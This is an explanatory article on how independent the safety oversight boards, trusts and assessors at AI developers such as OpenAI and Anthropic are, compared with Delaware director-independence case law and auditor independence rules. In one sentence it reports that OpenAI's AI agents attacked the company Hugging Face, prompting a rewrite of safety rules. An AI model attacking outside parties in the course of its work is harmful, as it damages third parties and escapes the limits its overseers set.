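# Perceived and actual independence of safety oversight boards at AI developers

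## What makes a safety overseer independent, and who has to believe it

A safety overseer at an AI developer is a person or group that checks the company's decisions about whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have several kinds of overseer, including board committees, trusts, internal safety groups and outside assessors. "Oversight body" is a general term for all of them.

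The people who run an AI developer have reasons to release early. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that commercial pressure might lead a company to cut corners on safety. An overseer helps only if it can disagree with the chief executive and other senior executives, and outsiders can rely on its work only if they believe it can do so.

### Actual, perceived and formal independence

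An overseer has actual independence when it is able and willing to decide against management or the company's commercial interest. A committee that would never use its veto lacks actual independence, as does a determined critic with no say in the decision. Perceived independence is an audience's belief that an overseer has actual independence. This belief varies between audiences, so investors may trust a committee that the company's engineers regard as a formality. Formal independence means meeting written criteria, such as no recent employment by the company and no large payments from it.

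Auditors have long drawn a similar distinction between independence in fact and independence in appearance. Accountants need both, according to a summary of their rules by IFAC (the International Federation of Accountants). Law Insider's *independence in appearance definition*, from a dictionary of contract terms, describes the latter as avoiding circumstances so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. This third party is hypothetical and knows all the relevant facts. An engineer deciding whether to report a safety flaw has only rumours and experience to go on, so she may judge the overseer's independence differently.

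Three imaginary committee members show that a person can have one kind of independence without the others. A research director draws a salary from the company and is an old friend of its chief executive, so she fails the checklist and her colleagues expect her to go along, but she would vote to stop a release that she thought dangerous. A professor has no ties on paper and passes the checklist, but he hopes that the company will fund his laboratory and always votes with management, and the staff don't believe he is independent. A retired judge has everyone's trust, but also has an undisclosed consulting contract with the company and would vote to protect it.

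### Independent of whom

An overseer can be independent of management and still be influenced by investors or by her own shareholdings. Management has influence because the chief executive controls jobs, budgets and much of the information inside the company. Investors may want a release that the chief executive would rather postpone. Schuett and colleagues describe how new investors who care more about profit can gradually pull a company away from safety, a process they call mission drift. Even an overseer who answers to nobody loses money by delaying a profitable model if she holds shares in the company. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, many experts in the field hold equity in those companies. That leaves fewer people with the relevant knowledge and no financial stake.

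Career incentives and ideology are harder to put in a checklist than shareholdings. An assessor who owns no shares in the company but wants its contract next year still has a reason to be agreeable. Someone who joins a committee convinced that all further AI development is reckless, or that fears about it are nonsense, may have no ties to the company and still fail to weigh the evidence on a particular model. Outsiders learn as little about a particular model from a committee that refuses every model as from one that approves every model. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for auditors who are free of political as well as commercial influence.

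### Boards, nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors sets its priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its chief executive. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls the board the only body that oversees senior management's decisions, and argues that without it executives can put short-term performance ahead of risk. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees of a few directors, such as the audit committee that American law requires of listed companies.

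Directors often lack information. Schuett and colleagues point out that many work part-time and rely on what management gives them. Some companies address this with an internal audit department, whose staff examine the company's procedures and report to the board's audit committee instead of to the managers they examine. Companies may call the department "independent", though its staff remain employees.

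In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. A nonprofit parent has no shareholders and controls a for-profit company, usually by choosing its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that oversees safety across both organisations. The Foundation's board and the company's board can have different members. When Paul Christiano, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, he became only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the Foundation.

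The company beneath the Foundation is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Directors can still favor profit when they balance these interests, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stricter commitment before they let OpenAI take this form. Its directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards this as the most important of OpenAI's twenty concessions. PBC status changes what directors may consider, but it does not change who chooses them or create a separate overseer.

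### Appointment, pay, information and power

The legal researcher Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, takes the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as a model. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank lives on interest from government securities instead of money that Congress allocates. Those protections cover appointment, removal and pay. An overseer at an AI developer also needs information about the models and some power over what happens to them. The usual pattern, from which individual bodies depart, looks like this:

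| Oversight body | Who appoints and removes members | Who pays them | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | The board, which shareholders or a parent elect | The company or its parent | Whatever they request, mostly as management prepares it | A release, if the board gives them that power |
| Trust | The company at first; later its own rules | Usually the company | Reports that the company agrees to share | Little directly; they act through directors whom they elect |
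| Advisory council | The company, which can also dissolve it | The company, often by the meeting | Matters that the company brings to them | Nothing, though they can object or resign in public |
| Internal safety group | Management | The company, as salary | The most, including daily work | Nothing finally; they recommend |
| Outside assessor | The company, by contract | Often the company | What the contract allows | Nothing, though they may publish |

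OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal safety overseer. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, the group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then recommends whether to proceed. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, makes all final decisions and may act without the group. The board can reverse these decisions.

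Caputo had already pointed out a weakness in an earlier version. To act as a counterweight to the chief executive, the board needs information from groups whose membership the chief executive controls. He proposed that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected against removal, and that the company set aside funding for their work that does not depend on its growth. He conceded that these changes would slow decisions and leave fewer resources for useful products. The earlier version at least had the chief executive consult the board on appointments, whereas the 2025 text gives the board no part in them.

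These rules may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version after its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes decisions that "may be reviewed" with the group, which does not require anyone to consult it.

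Schuett and colleagues judge external boards more independent and more credible than internal ones, but expect them to wait longer for information and to understand the company's inner workings less well. Internal boards learn more, but senior management can disband them. Meta set up an elaborate structure to distance itself from its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. The board can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board in the industry with binding powers, and they expected many companies to oppose one because it would limit their own power. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues that AI companies need overseers with "decisional"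 independence, which emphasizes the power to make decisions.

Assessors who work inside a company can also have limited access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that outside researchers from four organisations would work within the company as embedded assessors and report on its safety. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

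### How common such bodies are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) provides the best count. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They studied the safety frameworks, or public policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks, of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, taken from earlier work by Campos and colleagues that adapts practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

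They found board-level oversight of risk at three of the twelve companies. OpenAI scored 90% because the SSC can demand reports and the board can reverse decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% because its board or the risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on models, but has no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10% or less. On a separate criterion for bodies outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no shares in the company. Ten companies scored zero on that criterion. The board criterion alone gives a lopsided comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, since Anthropic leads by 49% to 35% across all the governance criteria.

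Other safeguards are even rarer. Seven of the twelve frameworks don't mention internal audit of AI risk, and none includes a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

All these scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework had promised. Companies also earn points for having a procedure, whatever its quality. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90% as an advisory committee even though the chief executive's side appoints every member, and 50% on the separate question of whether anyone can challenge management. The Anthropic scores are based on a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third of the twelve companies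 scored. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them, but auditors' rules on the appearance of independence are aimed at ties like this one.

### Whose belief matters

Staff usually learn of a problem first, and they choose whether to report it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could receive whistleblowers' reports, but only if employees trust it. Someone who expects the overseer to give her name to her boss will keep quiet, however honest the overseer is. Anthropic's framework addresses this fear by letting staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously to the executive in charge of that policy, and reports about that executive can go to the board. The terms for OpenAI's embedded assessors may discourage staff from speaking up. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, said that if an employee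 without prior approval contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to further employees, but a nervous employee may still not want the company to know about the conversation.

A safety committee that stops a release costs investors money. They can accept the loss more easily if they think the committee has seen a real danger. If they think it is acting on ideology, or in a quarrel with the chief executive, they have reason to fight the decision and replace the people who made it. The committee's legal authority may then be of little use, because a company that constantly needs new capital cannot easily ignore its investors.

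Regulators have to decide how much checking to leave to the company. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made oversight by Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI's new structure. California law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. In both cases, public authorities rely on work done inside the company. IFAC's *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide to the accountants' code of ethics, states that to rely on an auditor's report, users must have confidence that nobody has compromised the auditor's judgment.

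### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much that confidence matters. Suppose a new model has a 70% chance of being safe. An independent committee approves 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A captured committee, one that does what management wants, approves everything. If the company announces that its committee has approved the model, how sure should an outsider be that the model is safe?

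Take 1,000 such models, of which 700 are safe and 300 unsafe. The independent committee approves 665 of the safe ones and 60 of the unsafe ones, 725 in all. An observer who is certain of its independence should therefore put the chance of safety at 665/725, or about 92%. An observer certain of capture learns nothing from the approval and stays at 70%. For anyone in between, let *q* be the probability that she gave to independence before the announcement. Her belief after it is

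P(safe | approved) = (0.665*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*)) / (0.725*q* + 1 − *q*).

When *q* = 0.5, this comes to about 79%. Her belief in the committee's independence also falls from 50% to about 42% after the approval, because captured committees approve more often.

Now suppose that the committee really is independent, and that a regulator will rely on its approval only at 85% confidence or more. A regulator that starts out 50% sure of the committee's independence reaches only 79%, so it orders new tests or delays the release, even though the committee's work justifies 92%. To reach 85%, the regulator would have had to start out about 75% sure of the committee's independence.

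The opposite mistake is to trust a captured committee. The observer then puts the chance of an unsafe model at about 8% when it is 30%, and may drop precautions. She would do better to ignore the committee, because she would then keep the correct estimate of 30% and go on looking for other evidence.

Of the 275 models that the independent committee refuses, 35 are safe, so a refusal lowers the chance that a model is safe to about 13%. Because the captured committee in this example never refuses a model, a single refusal also proves the committee's independence to anyone who doubted it. In practice, management could let a captured committee block a minor product for show, but a refusal that costs the company a lot of money is harder to stage.

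## Directors in Delaware courts: when meeting the checklist is not enough

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors owe them. Delaware has a specialised business court, the Court of Chancery, where judges decide cases without a jury. Appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. These courts have often had to decide whether a director could be impartial about someone she had known for years. The leading cases don't involve AI, but the same rules apply to members of a company board's safety committee because they are directors.

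### The stock exchanges' checklist

Most directors of a listed company must be independent under the rules of the exchange where its shares trade. The New York Stock Exchange sets out its test in section 303A.02 of NYSE's *Listed Company Manual*. The board must decide that a director has no "material relationship" with the company, after considering commercial, banking, consulting, legal, charitable and family ties, among others. The manual also lists ties that disqualify a director whatever the board thinks of her. Nasdaq's Rule 5605(a)(2) has the same structure and some different numbers, as Latham & Watkins' *Independence Day* and Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent* show in their comparisons:

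| Tie to the company | New York Stock Exchange | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Employment by the company | None in the last three years | None in the last three years |
| Pay, apart from directors' fees and pensions | At most $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years | At most $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years |
| Yearly payments between the company and the director's own firm | At most $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater | At most $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |
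| Shares in the company | No bar by themselves | No bar by themselves |

Suppose a director runs a consultancy with revenue of $10 million a year, $600,000 of it from the company on whose board she sits. She passes the New York Stock Exchange's independence test, which allows her up to $1 million, but fails Nasdaq's, which allows up to $500,000. The limit on pay is equally arbitrary. Mondaq (2008) reported that both exchanges were raising it from $100,000 to match the threshold at which US securities rules require companies to disclose dealings with insiders.

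The exchange allows independent directors to hold large amounts of stock because "the concern is independence from management". A director with her own money in the company has good reason to stop a chief executive from wasting it. But a director with $20 million in shares still counts as independent even if she would lose $2 million because delaying an AI model would cut the share price by a tenth.

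The New York Stock Exchange's independence tests don't count gifts to a charity or university as business payments. A company only has to disclose large gifts to an organisation where one of its independent directors is an executive officer. A professor can therefore pass the numerical tests even if the company and its chief executive give millions to her university.

Some companies are exempt from part of the checklist. The New York Stock Exchange doesn't require a majority of independent directors if one person or company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. If OpenAI were listed, it might qualify, since its nonprofit parent chooses its directors.

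### Who decides whether to sue an executive

Delaware judges usually consider a director's independence when a shareholder claims that executives have harmed the company and that the company should sue them. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, if the board wrongly refuses or if asking the board would be futile. Asking is futile when at least half of the board cannot judge the lawsuit impartially. The shareholder must make this case in her complaint, with specific facts, before she has any right to question witnesses or obtain the company's emails.

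The board can try again later to end the suit by appointing a special litigation committee of directors who had no part in the alleged wrongdoing. The committee investigates and can ask the court to dismiss the case, but it then has to prove that it is independent.

Derivative suits need shareholders, and the OpenAI Foundation has none. State attorneys general supervise the directors of charities like it.

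### Oracle's professors and Martha Stewart's friends

In January 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares at $30 or more. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, sold more than $894 million worth. On 1 March the company announced that its earnings would fall short of its forecast, and its share price dropped 21% in a day. Shareholders accused the four of trading on inside information. Oracle appointed a special litigation committee of two directors who had joined the board after these events, Joseph Grundfest and Hector Garcia-Molina, both tenured professors at Stanford. The committee's lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and its 1,110-page report recommended dropping the case.

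In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (Strine 2003), Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the suit after learning of ties to Stanford that the committee's report barely mentioned. One of the accused, Michael Boskin, was also a Stanford professor and had taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, had given the university $4.1 million of his own money, some of it to the law school and the economics institute with which Grundfest worked. Lucas also chaired a family foundation that had given another $11.7 million. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford, and he had considered a $170 million scholarship programme there.

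Strine accepted that neither professor had reason to fear for his job. Both had tenure, and he saw no evidence that either had to raise money for the university. They had also offered to give up their committee fees. But he thought it would be hard enough for them to accuse a fellow director of insider trading, without also having to accuse a colleague and two benefactors of their university. The committee lost because it had failed to remove reasonable doubt about its impartiality, even though Strine didn't find that the professors were biased.

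In 2004 Strine threw out the claims against Ellison and Oracle's finance chief before trial, for lack of evidence. The committee may well have been right about the claims, but Oracle had chosen investigators whose conclusions the court couldn't accept, and the litigation went on for more than a year after their report.

Martha Stewart's company, which sold magazines and household goods under her name, won its case with weaker evidence of independence. Stewart had sold shares in the biotechnology company ImClone in December 2001. Monica Beam, a shareholder, alleged that the sale was illegal and had damaged Stewart's company, which depended on her reputation. Two of the six directors, Stewart and the company's president, could not judge the matter impartially, so Beam needed to raise doubt about the independence of only one of the other four. Her best candidate was Darla Moore, a longstanding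 friend of Stewart's. The two had attended the same wedding reception, *Fortune* had written about their friendship, and Moore had joined the board when another friend of Stewart's left it.

The Court of Chancery called Moore's position "quite a close call" but dismissed the suit. It reasoned that a director with a professional reputation would harm her own career by neglecting her duties. The Supreme Court agreed in *Beam v. Stewart*, in an opinion by Chief Justice Veasey (2004). *Recent Delaware Supreme Court Decision Clarifies Definition of Independence of Directors* (2005) quotes a passage saying that friendship or an outside business relationship isn't enough by itself. The relationship has to be of a kind that produces bias. Stewart held 94% of the shareholders' votes and could remove any director, but that didn't change the result.

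The burden of proof explains much of the difference between these outcomes. Delaware judges presume that directors are faithful to their duties, and Beam had to overcome that presumption with what she could find in newspapers and public filings. In the Oracle case, the committee had to prove its own independence, and its opponents had already obtained the documents that revealed the donations. When the evidence leaves a judge unsure, the side with the burden loses. A committee that had to prove Moore's independence might have failed, since the judge thought that a few more details about the friendship could have changed the outcome.

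Veasey wrote that a court must ask "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" Under the exchange checklist, a director is either independent or not, but a Delaware judge might find the same director independent in a dispute about a supplier and not in one about the chief executive.

### A shared aeroplane

Shareholders who challenged a director's independence still found it hard to win on the basis of friendship. They usually won by showing financial ties, and Potter Anderson (2017), a Delaware law firm, could identify only a handful of rulings in which a personal relationship outside the family had been enough. In one of them, *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), a shareholder wanted Zynga, a maker of online games, to sue insiders who had sold shares before the price fell. Ellen Siminoff, one of the directors who would have had to decide whether to sue, owned a private aeroplane with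 her husband and Mark Pincus, Zynga's founder and controlling shareholder.

The Delaware Supreme Court held that co-owning an aeroplane suggested a friendship close enough to influence a person's judgment as family ties would. Few people buy aircraft together, and those who do must keep agreeing about how to use and pay for them. Guests at the same wedding reception, by contrast, may hardly know each other. Neither stock exchange lists joint ownership of property as a disqualifying tie.

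Two other Zynga directors were partners in an investment firm that held a stake in the company, and Zynga's own board had not classed them as independent under Nasdaq's rules. The judges counted that against the two directors, writing that the exchange's criteria are relevant even though Delaware's test is different. A director who fails the exchange's checklist will therefore have trouble in court, and passing it may not prevent that.

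### Blue Bell's board and the duty to oversee safety

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* the Delaware Supreme Court considered both a director's loyalty to the chief executive and the board's failure to oversee safety. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, recalled all its products in April 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. It stopped production, laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to take expensive emergency investment. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued on the company's behalf, alleging that Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and Greg Bridges, the head of operations, had knowingly disregarded the risk of contamination, and that the directors had made no effort to oversee food safety. The Court of Chancery dismissed both claims. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) reports that the Supreme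 Court unanimously revived them in June 2019. Strine (2019), by then chief justice, wrote the opinion.

The claim against the executives depended on one director, W. J. Rankin. Blue Bell's board had fifteen votes, five of them held by an investor's representative, and Marchand needed to raise doubt about eight. The lower court found doubt about only seven, which did not include Rankin's. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an administrative assistant in 1981. Rankin rose to chief financial officer, joined the board in 2004 and retired from his job in 2014. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 and put Rankin's name on a building at a local college.

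The lower court had reasons to treat Rankin as independent. He no longer worked for the company, and the complaint didn't specify who gave what amount towards the building. He had also defied Kruse in 2016. The board voted to separate Kruse's jobs of chief executive and chairman, Kruse threatened to resign, and every director except Rankin and the investor's representative gave way.

Strine thought this vote proved little, because suing a man is much harder than disagreeing with him about his job title. He had made the same point in the Oracle case, writing that refusing a friend's request must be easier than accusing him of serious wrongdoing. Rankin owed his career and a public honour to the Kruses, so there was reasonable doubt that he could decide impartially whether to sue one of them. By this reasoning, a safety committee's refusal to release a minor product is weak evidence that it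 would accuse the chief executive of hiding a danger.

The second claim rested on a duty named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Court of Chancery case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board's attention, and then to monitor it. They breach the duty if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously ignore it. Delaware treats either failure as disloyalty, which matters to directors personally because a company's charter can excuse them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

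Marchand built his case on the minutes of board meetings, which he had obtained through a shareholder's right to inspect company records. Inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into food and open containers of ingredients. Management learned of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes for those years recorded no discussion of listeria and only one mention of sanitation, in September 2014, when Bridges told the board that an outside audit "went well". The board first discussed the problem in February 2015, two days after a limited recall, and then left the response to management. In March it passed a resolution in support of the chief executive.

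According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors replied that government inspectors visited the plants, employees had safety manuals, and managers regularly briefed the board on operations. Strine answered that the inspections and manuals informed management, not the board, and that general briefings couldn't be enough because managers mention operations at almost every board meeting of every company. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made little but ice cream, so the board itself had to try to monitor it.

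Because the case was at an early stage, the court took Marchand's allegations as true and decided only that he could try to prove them. The duty is also easier to satisfy than Blue Bell's defeat suggests. Judges ask whether the board tried to create a reporting system, not whether the system worked. They had dismissed an earlier suit against a bank's directors because the board had procedures and received periodic reports, even though the bank had paid $50 million over violations of anti-money-laundering law. They had also dismissed a suit over deaths linked to General Motors cars because the company had a system for reporting risks to its board.

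An AI developer's shareholders could argue that dangerous behaviour by its models is as central to the company as listeria was to Blue Bell. Their claim would be harder to win if that behaviour broke no law, because *Caremark* claims mostly concern legal compliance and judges are reluctant to punish directors for bad business risks. California's requirement that large developers follow their own published safety frameworks would help the shareholders, since it makes some safety failures legal violations. But a board that receives regular reports on its models has probably met the basic duty, even if it has no risk committee and the reports are poor. Because the duty also concerns what the board sees, a board full of the chief executive's friends could satisfy it, while a board made up entirely of outsiders would breach it by never asking about safety.

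### Shares in a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation code protects the directors of a public benefit corporation when they balance profit against the company's other obligations. Their decision must be informed and disinterested, and at least one person of sound judgment would have to approve of it.

Although profit is on one side of that balance, Section 365(c) provides that owning shares does not *alone* give a director a conflict of interest in such a decision, unless it would also do so at an ordinary company. A director of Anthropic with a large shareholding can therefore vote on whether safety justifies a costly delay and still count as disinterested. But if she received a special payment on the day of release, her interest would differ from other shareholders', and she would have a conflict at any kind of company.

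The rule has a practical purpose because startups often pay directors in shares. Without the rule, almost any decision that balanced profit against the public interest could lead to a dispute over the directors' motives. But the rule leaves out the financial interest that matters most when a safety committee considers a delay. A developer that wants overseers with no stake in the share price has to impose this condition itself, as Anthropic does for its trustees.

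### The 2025 law

In March 2025 Delaware moved its law closer to the exchange checklist. Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) rewrote section 144 of the corporation code, which covers transactions in which directors, officers or controlling shareholders have a personal interest. It created safe harbours, which are procedures that protect a transaction from challenge. For many deals with a controlling shareholder, approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors is enough. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that following the procedure shields directors and the controlling shareholder from damages and from court orders undoing the deal.

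The safe harbours therefore depend on who counts as disinterested. The new section 144 gives a director of a listed company a heightened presumption of disinterestedness if she isn't a party to the transaction and the board has determined that she meets the exchange's independence criteria. If the transaction involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the criteria to her ties with that shareholder. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" that she has a material interest in the transaction, or a material relationship with someone who does.

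An unlisted company can use the safe harbours but not the presumption, so the presumption would cover Anthropic's directors only if Anthropic listed its shares. SB 21 deals with transactions, such as a contract to buy computing power from a firm the chief executive owns. A decision to release a model is not normally such a transaction, and the new section 144 does not relieve a board of its duty to monitor safety. It is less clear how far judges will extend the presumption to the question in the Blue Bell case, which was whether a director could decide impartially whether to sue.

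Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, soon challenged SB 21 in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. He argued that the law unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that shareholders already had, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Academic critics had raised the first objection while the bill was under debate. On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and several other law firms' accounts confirm the ruling. The judges ruled on the legislature's power to pass the law, not on whether the Clearway deal was fair. Clearway's general counsel told Insurance Journal that the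 company would keep defending itself against the fairness claims in the Court of Chancery.

### Predictable rules and the ties they miss

Supporters of SB 21 wanted companies to know in advance whether a committee would stand up in court. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents the law as a way to restore predictability after rulings that had widened judicial review of deals with controlling shareholders. The Blue Bell case gives the supporters' argument some support, because two Delaware courts read the same complaint about Rankin and reached opposite conclusions, which a company's lawyers could hardly have predicted. Potter Anderson, which represented the state in *Rutledge*, notes that Delaware officials also feared losing franchise fees if companies moved elsewhere.

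A predictable checklist can miss the tie that matters, and do so in foreseeable ways. Rankin retired in 2014, so he would have cleared the exchanges' three-year limit on past employment by the end of 2017, the year Marchand sued, but his gratitude to the Kruse family had no time limit. Because the list is published, a company can also look for loyal directors who happen to pass it.

In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied directors' social ties to the chief executive at America's hundred largest companies between 1996 and 2005. These ties included a shared university, military service, home region, academic discipline or industry, and acquaintances in common. By the usual test of financial and family ties, 87% of the boards were independent. When Hwang and Kim also counted social ties, the figure fell to 62%.

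Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less than those that passed only the usual one. They also tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly. This is good evidence that the checklist misses something, though it doesn't prove that friendship raised anyone's pay. Companies with well-connected chief executives may differ in other ways, and two people who attended the same university may never have met. The study also didn't cover safety decisions.

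Counting every social tie would also exclude many of the people who can judge an AI model, because they have studied or worked with those who build it. A challenger can still rebut SB 21's presumption, but she needs facts about private friendships to do so. In the Oracle case, the donations came to light only because the plaintiffs could demand documents. A better compromise would use the checklist to exclude people with obvious ties and then consider everyone else's remaining ties, which the company would have to disclose. The New York exchange partly does this by asking broadly about material relationships, although the board answers the question about its own members.

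### Whether appearances count

Delaware courts test for actual independence. In the Oracle case, Strine framed the question as whether a director is, "for any substantial reason", unable to decide with only the company's best interests in mind. A judge can't observe a director's motives, so she infers them from facts such as donations, shared property and the length of a friendship, and asks whether those facts would raise a reasonable doubt about the director's independence. This is close to the auditors' test, which uses the view of a reasonable and informed third party, but auditors must avoid such doubts in advance, while a Delaware director usually has to answer them only when someone sues.

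Appearances count most for a special litigation committee. Veasey compared it to Caesar's wife, who had to be above reproach. The Stanford professors lost because of how their ties looked to a judge, who made no finding that the ties had affected their work. But directors in general are presumed to act in good faith, so a shareholder who has only suspicions will lose.

The court doesn't consider what employees or the public believe in either situation. An engineer who thinks the chief executive controls her company's safety committee can't bring a derivative suit unless she owns shares. Even if she does, her distrust isn't evidence, and she would need a fact like the aeroplane.

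## Auditors and British directors: rules that require the appearance of independence

American securities law disqualifies an auditor from checking a company's accounts if her ties to the company would make a reasonable investor doubt her impartiality, even if nobody shows that she was biased. The law does this because investors who have never met her rely on her opinion of the accounts. Britain's code for listed companies applies a milder version of the same idea to directors.

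### The reasonable investor

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance" under Rule 2-01 of its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. Under paragraph (b), the SEC will not recognise an auditor as independent if she is not capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she is not.

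The SEC first considers whether a relationship or service gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, requires the auditor to audit her own work, makes her act as the client's manager or employee, or makes her the client's advocate. An auditor who designs a client's accounting software, for example, will later have to check figures that the software produced. The rule also bans specific arrangements, such as a member of the audit team owning any shares in the client. The American exchanges set no such limit for independent directors.

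The test depends on what an imaginary investor who knows all the relevant facts would conclude, not on what real investors believe. The retired judge in the earlier example, whom everyone trusted, would fail because of his undisclosed consulting contract. The research director would also fail because she is an employee, even though she would have voted to stop a dangerous release. An auditor whom investors distrust because of a false rumour would pass.

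The international ethics code for accountants uses a "reasonable and informed third party" in place of the investor in the SEC's test. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires them to apply the third-party test when they evaluate threats to their objectivity. In IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2012), an earlier edition of the international code, the third party weighs only the facts available to the accountant at the time. An auditor who didn't know that a colleague owned shares in the client might therefore pass this test and fail the SEC's.

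### Provision 10

The UK Corporate Governance Code applies to companies listed in Britain, wherever they are incorporated. Under Provision 10, which White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024) reproduces, a board must name the non-executive directors, those without a management job, whom it considers independent. The provision lists circumstances that are likely to impair a director's independence "or could appear to impair" it:

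- employment by the company within the last five years
- a material business relationship with it within the last three years
- pay beyond a director's fee, or participation in its share option, performance pay or pension schemes
- close family ties with its advisers, directors or senior employees
- significant links with other directors through other companies or bodies
- representing a significant shareholder
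- more than nine years on the board

This list would have covered some of the ties that troubled the Delaware judges. When Marchand sued Blue Bell in 2017, Rankin had been on the board for thirteen years and had retired from his job only three years earlier. At Oracle, Grundfest was linked to a fellow director, Boskin, through Stanford. Friendships like Darla Moore's with Martha Stewart aren't on the list, but it isn't exhaustive, so a board could still consider one.

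Failing the British test has milder consequences. An American auditor who appears dependent is disqualified, but a British board can still call a director who fails the test independent if it clearly explains why. The Financial Reporting Council publishes the British code, and its guidance page, *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), describes the code as "not a rulebook" and leaves investors to judge whether a company's reasons are good enough.

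### Why an accurate audit isn't enough

The usual justification for these rules comes from a tax case, *United States v. Arthur Young & Co* (1984). The Internal Revenue Service wanted papers in which the accounting firm Arthur Young had analysed how much tax a client might still owe. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the firm could not keep such papers confidential as a lawyer can, because an auditor who certifies public accounts is not simply the client's advocate and has a duty to investors as well.

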